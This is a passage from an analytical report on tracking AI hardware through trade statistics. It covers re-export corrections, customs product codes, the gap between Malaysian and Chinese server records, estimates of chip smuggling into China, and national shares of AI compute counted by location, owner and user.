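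Taiwan supplied 60% of the hub's imports, so the formula assigns it 60% of the hub's re-exports to each buyer and assigns South Korea the other 40%. Avoiding double counting requires subtracting the same amounts from the suppliers' exports to the hub.

| Trade, in millions of dollars | As recorded by exporters | After reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to hub | 60 | 12 |
| South Korea to hub | 40 | 8 |
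| Hub to India | 60 | 10 |
| Hub to Vietnam | 30 | 0 |
| Taiwan to India | 0 | 30 |
| South Korea to India | 0 | 20 |
| Taiwan to Vietnam | 0 | 18 |
| South Korea to Vietnam | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 190 | 110 |

The factories in this example made $110 million of equipment, so the second column has the right total.

The formula may still assign goods to the wrong countries. Suppose all the goods from Taiwan were AI servers and all those from South Korea were memory, and that India bought only servers and Vietnam only memory. India actually received $50 million of servers through the hub and Vietnam received none, but the formula assigns $30 million to India and $18 million to Vietnam. An analyst couldn't detect this error from the totals, because the formula's estimate of Taiwan's share of the re-exports, $48 million, is close to the true $50 million.

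Running the calculation separately for each product code would solve the problem here, because servers and memory have different codes. It wouldn't help if the hub sold AI servers to one buyer and ordinary servers to the other, since both can fall under the same code. Assuming that both buyers get the same mix of goods is also a bad idea where export controls bar one of them from purchasing the most powerful chips, because the formula would still assign that buyer a share of those chips.

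Hong Kong's chip imports provide a more realistic test. According to the World Trade Atlas, mainland China supplied 33.5% of them in 2024 and Taiwan 20.9%. (The underlying data count Taiwan under "Other Asia".) The formula would therefore treat a third of Hong Kong's chip exports to mainland China as Chinese chips returning to China. Some chips do return, but an analyst might reasonably decide that most don't, and exclude China from the list of suppliers when it is also the buyer. That raises Taiwan's estimated share of the re-exports to China from 21% to 31%. Another 16% of Hong Kong's chip imports came from Singapore, which is also a hub, so the analyst would need to trace some of those chips back a further step.

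Jones and colleagues describe Hong Kong as the only economy that publishes comprehensive re-export data with both origin and destination for detailed products, so analysts don't have to guess where its re-exports come from or go. If a hub with the same trade kept poorer records, analysts would have to choose between estimates of Taiwan's share that differ by ten percentage points.

The formula also needs to correct for the hub's markup. If markup made up a quarter of the value of the invented hub's re-exports, the $80 million of equipment it sent on cost it only $60 million. The formula should reassign that $60 million to the suppliers and leave $20 million with the hub as payment for its services. The hub must then have kept $40 million of the imported equipment, twice as much as in the table, which matters more for locating hardware than who earned the markup.

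Double counting can also return after the correction if an analyst combines exporters' and importers' records. When India follows the UN rule, its import statistics already list $50 million from Taiwan and $10 million from the hub. An analyst who adds the reassigned $30 million from Taiwan and $20 million from South Korea gets $110 million of imports for a country that received $60 million. The reassigned figures can replace the hub's export records or serve as a check on India's import records, but they should not be added to India's records. If India's records are good, the formula is unnecessary. It is most useful for buyers that publish no data or, like Germany in the Rotterdam example, record only where a shipment last came from.

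### Ports and states inside the United States

A stop can also be mistaken for a destination within a country. Much of the AI hardware that enters the United States comes by truck. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) finds that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related goods. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, describes Mexico as largely an assembler for the American market. In the second quarter of 2025, 82% of Mexico's exports of servers, graphics cards and related parts went to the United States, according to the note's accessible data.

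American import statistics can locate an imported server by customs district of entry or by state of destination. The district of entry is the group of ports where the importer clears the goods. Districts don't always follow state lines. El Paso's, for example, includes Santa Teresa, New Mexico. The U.S. Census Bureau defines the state of destination as the state where the goods are going, as far as is known when the importer files the entry summary, the customs form for the shipment. If the goods stop at a warehouse there, following them further would require tracking them through domestic wholesalers.

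In a hypothetical example, a factory in Ciudad Juárez assembles 100 servers and trucks them across the border to El Paso. Forty go to a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Another 40 go to a warehouse in Fort Worth, where a server builder tests them and sends them to Virginia a month later. The last 20 go straight to Ohio.

| State | By district of entry | By state of destination | By site |
|---|---|---|---|
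| Texas | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Virginia | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Ohio | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Counting by customs district places 60 servers in the wrong state, and counting by state of destination places 40 in the wrong state. Analysts can correct the difference between the first two columns with the U.S. Census Bureau's annual series, which includes both. Customs data cannot show that 40 of the servers are in Virginia. Finding them requires a record from the warehouse or the data centre.

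Importers rarely leave the state blank on their forms. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. General Imports of Goods by State* (2025), entries with an unreported state totaled only $97 million in the first nine months of 2025. Another $21.4 billion of shipments whose value the Bureau only estimated also had no state. Together, the two categories made up 0.8% of imports. Because nearly all imports by value are assigned to a state, the table looks more precise about final locations than it is.

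American export statistics record both the port of exit and the state where the goods began their journey to that port. The state is a better guide to where the goods came from, but it can also be wrong when goods stop on the way. Grain from farms up the Mississippi can count as Louisiana's exports because exporters combine it into new shipments at New Orleans.

Graphics boards bound for the factory in Ciudad Juárez could produce the same result. Suppose a distributor sends $30 million of them directly from California and $20 million from a Texas warehouse that received them from Oregon, and all $50 million leaves through El Paso. Texas's exports are $50 million when counted by port of exit, but $20 million when counted by the state where movement began, with the other $30 million assigned to California and none to Oregon. If the boards all came from Taiwan, no American state made any of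 them. Many might never have formally entered the US market. Jones and colleagues explain that goods still count as US re-exports if they leave an American bonded warehouse or foreign-trade zone (an area where importers can store goods without paying tariffs) in unchanged condition.

### Servers, boards and chips in the product codes

All these figures depend on identifying AI hardware in the trade data. Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, the World Customs Organization's list of product codes. The first six digits are the same everywhere, and countries can add more. None of the six-digit codes is specific to AI. The code for processors, for example, covers both AI chips and laptop processors.

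A longer customs code doesn't necessarily track chip imports better. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. De Soyres and colleagues note that imports under this code are far lower than expected from the number of chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. They think this is probably because factories abroad first mount the chips on boards or in servers, so customs records a board or a server.

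They therefore define AI-related trade as total trade under three six-digit codes that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. The table gives an example product for each code, along with trade between Taiwan and the United States from January to July 2025, in billions of dollars, summed from the Federal Reserve's monthly data.

| Code | Example | US record of imports | Taiwan's record of exports |
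|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50, processing units | Nvidia DGX server | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80, other units | Nvidia HGX board, which holds a server's AI chips | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30, parts and accessories | Nvidia GeForce graphics card | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| Total | | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Under the middle code, Taiwan records almost $24 billion more in exports to the United States than the United States records in imports from Taiwan, but the totals differ by only about $2 billion. The two customs offices seem to be classifying much the same goods differently, and how they classify them can change quickly. Taiwan's exports under the parts code rose nearly fivefold from June to July 2025, while American imports under that code fell slightly.

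Adding up the codes doesn't remove every discrepancy. Taiwan's total was 28% lower than the American total in January 2025 and 39% higher in February. Goods in transit at the end of a month could account for some of the difference, so comparing several months at once is safer.

The three codes also include some products that have little to do with AI, such as gaming cards and ordinary servers, and leave out the network equipment that connects AI servers. Other economists use broader definitions. The World Trade Organization's definition has about 100 product lines, from raw silicon to finished servers, and covers around 15% of world trade, compared with about 2% for the three codes. Waugh used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes by whether companies use the products to build or run AI infrastructure. By that definition, AI-related goods were 23% of US imports in 2025, compared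 with about 6% for the three codes.

Waugh's list is suitable for measuring how the AI boom affects trade, since a data centre needs transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips. It is too broad for locating compute, because a country can import many transformers without having any AI chips. Even with the narrow definition, anyone who converts the dollar values in customs data into chip counts must judge how much of the trade under each customs code is AI hardware, as Epoch AI does when it estimates national shares.

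Counting only chip imports leads to an even larger error, because customs records a server as a single product and doesn't count the chips inside separately, just as it doesn't count the wheels on an imported car. The United States recorded about $40 billion of chip imports in 2024, according to Miller, but imported $128 billion of goods under the Federal Reserve's three codes that year.

Miller estimates how many chips enter the country this way. He assumes that the United States uses 25% of the world's chips, in line with its share of world GDP, which comes to $156 billion. He puts domestic production at $68 billion, and subtracting both that and the recorded imports leaves around $50 billion of chips inside other goods. (He also says the United States makes 10% of the world's chips, which would be $63 billion, but this hardly changes the answer.)

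The true amount is probably higher. Miller explains that many of the $40 billion of imported chips are American chips returning from packaging plants in Malaysia, Mexico and elsewhere. His calculation subtracts those chips twice, once as production and once as imports. It also ignores chips that the United States makes and exports. A share based on GDP is likely too low for AI chips, because the United States has been building AI data centres faster than other countries.

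*AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (México, ¿Cómo Vamos?, 2026) reports that the US trade deficit in advanced technology reached $414.6 billion in 2025. Information and communications products, which include finished computers, made up more than 75% of the deficit, while electronic components made up only 3%.

Assembly creates another kind of double counting, which the OECD's correction doesn't remove. Mexico imported $11.0 billion of goods under the three codes in the second quarter of 2025, up from $4.7 billion a year earlier, and a significant portion came from Taiwan. If a Mexican factory puts a Taiwanese board into a server and sends it to Texas, trade statistics count the board once when it enters Mexico and again as part of the server. The server isn't a re-export, because the factory has made a new product. The world total of $272 billion that de Soyres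 and colleagues give for the first half of 2025 therefore counts some chips twice. Removing the double counting would require data on how much of each server's value came from imported parts.

The next edition of the Harmonized System may allow finer distinctions, since the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) announces 428 new subheadings. A separate code for AI servers would make them easier to count only if customs offices agreed on what belonged in it, and Taiwan and the United States already disagree about existing codes. Until customs offices agree, analysts should add up the related codes before treating a gap between two countries' records, such as Malaysia's and China's, as evidence of missing servers.

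## Servers shipped from Taiwan through Malaysia

In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier and up from $3.4 million in March 2023. The figures are from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Exports began rising sharply in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China, so people wondered whether the systems were passing through Malaysia to China.

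The $1.87 billion covers everything under customs heading 8471, from cheap laptops to AI servers, but laptops are unlikely to explain a 500-fold increase in two years. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month. Both figures are for computer systems and come from the International Trade Administration. A revision or a different set of codes might explain why the second is 28% higher. TrendForce also cites a post on X that puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors at $6.45 billion for January to April 2025, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. Some of the 2025 imports were probably stockpiled because a new US rule on chip exports was due to take effect on 15 May.

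### Where the servers could have gone

The simplest possibility is that the servers stayed in Malaysia, which was building data centres quickly. According to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, the country had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in November 2026, about half of it serving the Chinese market. At $25,000 per chip, $6.45 billion would buy 258,000 H100s, which would need a little under 0.2 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's world totals. Ordinary servers use part of the 1.4 gigawatts, and there was less capacity in early 2025, but the surge in imports doesn't by itself imply that any chips left the country.

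Companies may also have sent the hardware on lawfully. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, southern Malaysia, since 2023. It also reports that the American server builder Super Micro began shipping by the end of 2024 from a new plant there that can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Such plants need boards from Taiwan. Nvidia's HGX boards and finished servers both fall under heading 8471, so the "computer systems" shipped from Taiwan could include parts for Johor's factories. Lennart Heim, who drew attention to the surge, thought the goods might be going to Malaysia for processing before shipment elsewhere.

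The remaining possibility is that someone diverted the servers to China in breach of US controls. All three could be true of different servers. They would leave different traces:

| What happened to the servers | Malaysia's recorded exports | Machines in Malaysian data centres | China's recorded imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in Malaysia | No change | Rise | No change |
| Sent on lawfully | Rise | No change | Rise only with lawful sales to China |
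| Diverted to China | Little or no change | No change | May rise |

With complete data, an analyst could calculate the missing hardware by subtraction:

missing servers = imports + local production − recorded exports − increase in servers installed or stored in Malaysia

The calculation has to count a board only once if a Malaysian factory puts it into a server. The last term is the hard one to determine because Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so there is no register of licences to compare with what is in the buildings. A physical inventory would supply that term, especially if it listed serial numbers.

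In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit it needed and that its agreements barred resale to restricted destinations. Taiwan's statistics would correctly have recorded the rack as an export to Malaysia.

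### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

Without an inventory, analysts can compare Chinese and Malaysian trade records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap may have innocent causes.

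If freight and insurance added 10% to the price, which seems generous for such expensive machines, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion in China's records. Traders' markups could add more. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the exporters declared the original price and the importers declared double that, China would record $1.2 billion, still leaving $2.6 billion unexplained.

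Timing explains little of the gap. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in the Chinese figure, but China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so even a whole month of them would explain just 5% of the gap. Any servers still in transit at the end of 2025 would have the opposite effect. A large older stock is also unlikely, since Taiwan had only just started sending Malaysia servers in large numbers when the period began.

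Product codes could have a much larger effect, as they did in the records of Taiwan and the United States. If Malaysian exporters declared boards or parts and Chinese importers declared the same goods as servers, the gap could disappear once an analyst added up the codes. That wouldn't clear everyone involved, because adding up the codes would hide both false descriptions and honest disagreements. In June 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers that someone had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

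Those servers were in the airport's free-trade zone. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports 30 more there, worth $12.2 million. Goods that enter a free zone and leave again may never appear in a country's export statistics, so record-keeping could explain the whole $3.2 billion. That explanation wouldn't establish whether the shipments were lawful.

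The Chinese figure is also odd. Under the UN rule, a server that a Taiwanese factory built and a Malaysian company merely forwarded should count as Taiwanese, so it shouldn't be in the $3.8 billion. Either Chinese importers named Malaysia as the origin because the servers were shipped from there, or factories in Malaysia had built them.

The gap could be harmless if Malaysian factories built the servers. A plant in Johor might sell ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong that resells them in Shenzhen. Malaysia could then correctly record exports to Hong Kong, and China could correctly record imports from Malaysia. Super Micro's plant in Johor could have built up to 60,000 racks in 2025. Divided among that many racks, $3.2 billion is about $53,000 each. A full rack of servers normally costs more than that, so part of the plant's output would be enough to account for the $3.2 billion.

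Analysts can use Hong Kong's detailed re-export data to look up the value of Malaysian-made servers sent from there to mainland China. If it is about $3.2 billion, the recording rules explain the gap. If it is close to zero, Hong Kong did not record the servers as re-exports, and analysts have to look at other hubs, such as Singapore, whose re-exports are harder to trace. Prices per server would also help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, because a machine with eight advanced Nvidia chips costs many times as much.

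The direction of the gap favours deliberate misreporting as an explanation. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so a Chinese importer has much less to hide from customs than an exporter worried about American investigators. Differences in timing or product codes could just as easily have made Malaysia's figure the larger one. But this is an argument about motives, and a recording rule could produce the same pattern. Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, could not tell from mirror data alone which of several plausible causes explained a different gap in China's trade data.

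Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed $3.2 billion, because a diverted server would be missing from both sides of the comparison if its importer correctly declared it as Taiwanese.

### Estimating the total from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses different evidence to estimate smuggling into China by every route. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

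A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the smuggled total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale, and combines the results.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. One is the US indictment over Super Micro servers, at 141,000 H100e. The other is Megaspeed, at 111,000, which is the difference between what the company imported and what Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI then adjusts for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

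smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that was detected

Values near the middle of Epoch's ranges illustrate the calculation. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases, then subtracting 20% for inaccurate reporting, reduces the 282,000 to 153,000. If investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 612,000. If they detected 80%, it is 191,000, and if they detected 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's own simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

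The estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI based its rate partly on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is around 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The higher rates could be right, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

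The resale estimate is the number of sellers in China times the chips each one sells in a year, divided by the share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150. It assumes that a seller usually handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers rather than straight to an end user. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, which implies about 146,000 smuggled chips for the year. Epoch's full resale model, which also covers 2025 and converts chips into H100e, has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

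Much of this method comes from an earlier report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can easily exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

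Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later used the CNAS figure as a starting point for 2025. These are the median estimates, as Epoch AI compares them:

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's figures differ more from the others in H100e than in chip numbers because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer models. The rough agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 largely from CNAS too.

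Epoch AI's estimate has a similar problem. Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because averaging random draws from two distributions with long tails of very high values raises the median. The averaging also narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This narrowing would be fully justified if the two estimates had independent errors, but some cases appear in both, and nobody knows how many of the smuggled servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in China were also in the Super Micro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

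The Malaysian gap fits within these totals. At the prices and chip mixes in Epoch's larger cases, $3.2 billion of AI servers would equal roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a third of the median estimate.

### Shipment records and criminal charges

Individual shipments are better evidence of what the goods were. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records. Only some of them went through Malaysia.

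C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so a server recorded only as a "computer" would not be in the total. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Some of the shipments may have had an ordinary purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that Vietnam has chip-testing facilities and that a chip can make several trips for testing before it reaches a customer. Some of the most valuable entries lacked a weight or freight cost, which makes the records less trustworthy. The study is good evidence that restricted chips travelled along these routes, but it can't be scaled up to estimate how many did.

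The Super Micro indictment is a better check on scale. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that US authorities arrested a co-founder of the company and two colleagues in March 2026 for allegedly diverting servers to China in 2024 and 2025 through Taiwan and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia. A front company allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of these servers went to China, all from April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the front company's orders ended up there. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the diverted servers.

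The $510 million averages about $255 million a month, nearly twice the average monthly gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. If prosecutors are right, this one scheme was large enough to produce much of the gap, though it isn't clear how many of its servers went through Malaysia. The indictment isn't an independent check on Epoch's April estimate, because half of the alleged compute that the diversion calculation starts with comes from the indictment.

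A larger allegation followed in November 2026, when The Information reported that a network of companies had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If it is true, the publicly alleged total is well above the 282,000 H100e on Epoch's list, even after allowing for some overlap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, so those recorded imports could account for at most about half of the $7.5 billion.

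### Replies from Malaysia and Nvidia

Malaysia's government has promised to investigate but does not accept that diversion on this scale took place. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said in November 2026 that he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had traded or re-exported the chips. He says in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that investigators will check shipping manifests and customs declarations to find out who exported what. A Malaysian inquiry in 2025 found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, but it began with reports of a Chinese company using servers inside Malaysia, not of re-exports.

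Manifests and declarations are a weak test here because Malaysia's $0.6 billion figure comes from the same kind of paperwork, so a server missing from that figure may well be missing from them too. There are also few permits to check, because Malaysia has required them for exporting or transiting high-performance American AI chips only since July 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. No such permits existed for the first 18 of the 24 months in Epoch's comparison. Comparing import declarations with the machines now in the data centres would be more informative, and Johari has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers.

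Nvidia said in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, cited the company's own checks of data centres. Such checks can confirm that the chips in a building are where they should be, but to rule out diversion, Nvidia would have to compare those chips with everything the customer had bought. A comparison of this kind produced the figure of 50,000 missing chips in the Megaspeed case.

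Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries, after the United States tightened its licensing rules on 19 November 2026. The pause may help identify the source of the $3.8 billion, because Johor's factories can keep building ordinary servers while it lasts. If China's recorded imports from Malaysia hold up for many months, those factories are the likelier source. If the imports collapse soon after Taiwan's shipments stop, the case for diversion becomes considerably stronger.

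## National shares of AI chips by place, owner and user

Trade records between pairs of countries can show a gap, but estimating a country's share of the world's AI chips requires counting other countries' chips too. In 2026, Epoch AI released three datasets that divide the same stock of chips in different ways: AI Chip Imports by location, AI Chip Owners by the company that owns them, and AI Chip Users by the company that runs its work on them.

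Counting by place and counting by owner can give very different results for the same country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country occupies. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine elements, but production and operations in Switzerland are linked to only one. For Vietnam, the counts are one by company headquarters and four by location. According to the report, neither kind of link is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

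Epoch's figures for the United States are much closer to each other, but only by coincidence. They show that 72% of AI compute is located in the country and that five American companies own 71%. The two numbers cover different periods, and the second leaves out many American owners.

### Counting by place

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes AI Chip Imports as a database that combines customs records with data on domestic production. Customs records alone would miss a Huawei chip made and installed in China. By the database's count, 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

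Epoch's summary gives both shares as single numbers, without a range. The likely errors are easier to see from the sum that any estimate of this kind has to do for each country:

compute that stays = compute imported + compute produced at home − compute exported or re-exported

Subtracting exports from imports corrects for hubs such as Hong Kong and assemblers such as Mexico, but only if the analyst first converts dollars into chips. Suppose a country imports $10 billion of boards and exports all of them inside $14 billion of servers. Subtracting in dollars leaves it with minus $4 billion of AI hardware, while subtracting in chips correctly leaves it with none.

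Converting a dollar figure into a number of chips requires a price per chip. For its separate dataset on chip sales, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI compute, estimates how much came from each chip model and divides that amount by the model's price. It then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025.

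Customs data don't list chip models, so estimates based on them have a larger margin for error. If a country imports $10 billion of servers, an analyst might assume that 60% to 90% of that value is AI hardware and that each H100e costs $15,000 to $25,000, roughly the prices in Epoch's larger smuggling cases. The estimate would then range from 240,000 to 600,000 H100e.

An error in the assumed price affects national shares less than national totals, because a price that is too high lowers every country's count. Differences in which chips countries buy don't cancel out, though. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, and it has about 15% of the H100's rated performance. Unless it also cost 15% as much, using one world price would overstate China's share of compute.

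Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, reports that China received 18% of the chips in Epoch's data but less than 10% of the computing power. It also reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

So the overall 72% includes six months that the ownership data don't cover. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Weighting the annual shares accordingly gives the United States about 69% at the end of 2025:

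(6.7 million × 62% + 13.3 million × 72%) ÷ 20 million ≈ 69%

Another way to count by place is to list data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this for large installations and put about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) caution that site data for China include only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound. That lower bound applies only to the amount of compute in China. China's share could be higher or lower than 15%, because lists of sites also miss data centres in other countries.

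### Counting by owner

AI Chip Owners starts with an estimate of total chip sales, which Epoch AI divides among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. Epoch AI runs the same kind of simulation as in its smuggling estimate and reports the median and the 5th to 95th percentile range.

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%.

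The American total must be higher than 71%. The two main data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together had about 550,000 H100e, which adds nearly three percentage points, and smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave add more. If American companies owned at least 74% of compute and only 69% was in the United States, at least a million H100e of American-owned compute was abroad. This figure is rough because it is a small difference between two large estimates, but it fits with Epoch's remark that the big American cloud companies often build in other countries.

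Epoch puts about a fifth of the world's compute under "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips and government-supported projects. Calculating a complete set of national shares from the dataset requires deciding which countries those owners belong to.

Epoch also uses the word "owner" loosely. It is interested in which companies control compute, so it may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own through a joint venture. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 chips, it would probably list the Malaysian cloud operator as the owner, not the Cayman Islands company that holds title.

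The China category covers chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels, including Huawei chips. Smuggled chips are a separate series that readers have to switch on. Neither includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds, because the cloud companies own it.

The ownership figures can also include chips that aren't running yet, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, which can be months before anyone turns the chip on. Epoch estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

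### Counting by user

AI Chip Users covers five developers, which together used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025. These are the estimates from Epoch AI:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
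| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The method varies with what each company has disclosed. OpenAI published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into a number of chips by assuming a mix of chip models. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing that year gives a similar estimate.

The range for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is wide because its use of compute is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Epoch estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute but says that roughly half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as Search, and also uses some of the cloud half when business customers run its Gemini models.

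It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts as the user when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't operate. Epoch leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise it by 25%.

The five developers used 31% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, or 38% of the compute that was running, if that was 16 million H100e. All five have American parent companies. But DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so classifying users by their own headquarters would count about 8% of the compute sold as British rather than American.

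No Chinese developer is on the list, so an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies can use has to come from somewhere else.

### China's share by place, owner and access

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, adds up four sources of compute:

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
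| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first and third rows rely mostly on Epoch's sales data, and ChinaTalk has the most confidence in the first. ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented capacity "the mother of all uncertainties". To make it, ChinaTalk listed known clusters abroad that Chinese companies built or rent, gave each a range, and applied a multiplier to account for clusters nobody has found.

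ChinaTalk describes the total as about an eighth of the world's compute. Dividing 2.8 million by 20 million gives 14%, so a seventh is closer. China's share under the three definitions is then:

| Counted by | Estimate | China's share | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Epoch AI, imports | About 10% | Chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026, including Chinese-made ones |
| Owner | Epoch AI, owners | Just over 5% | Official purchases and Huawei chips to the end of 2025 |
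| Access | ChinaTalk | 14% (9–24%) | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus rented capacity, as of early 2026 |

ChinaTalk lists the Epoch figures it used, so most of the difference between the second and third rows can be traced. Legal imports and Huawei chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of 20 million, slightly above Epoch's share for Chinese owners. Nine smaller Chinese chip companies add 0.2 million, or one percentage point. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate adds 2.3 points, and rented capacity adds another 5.1.

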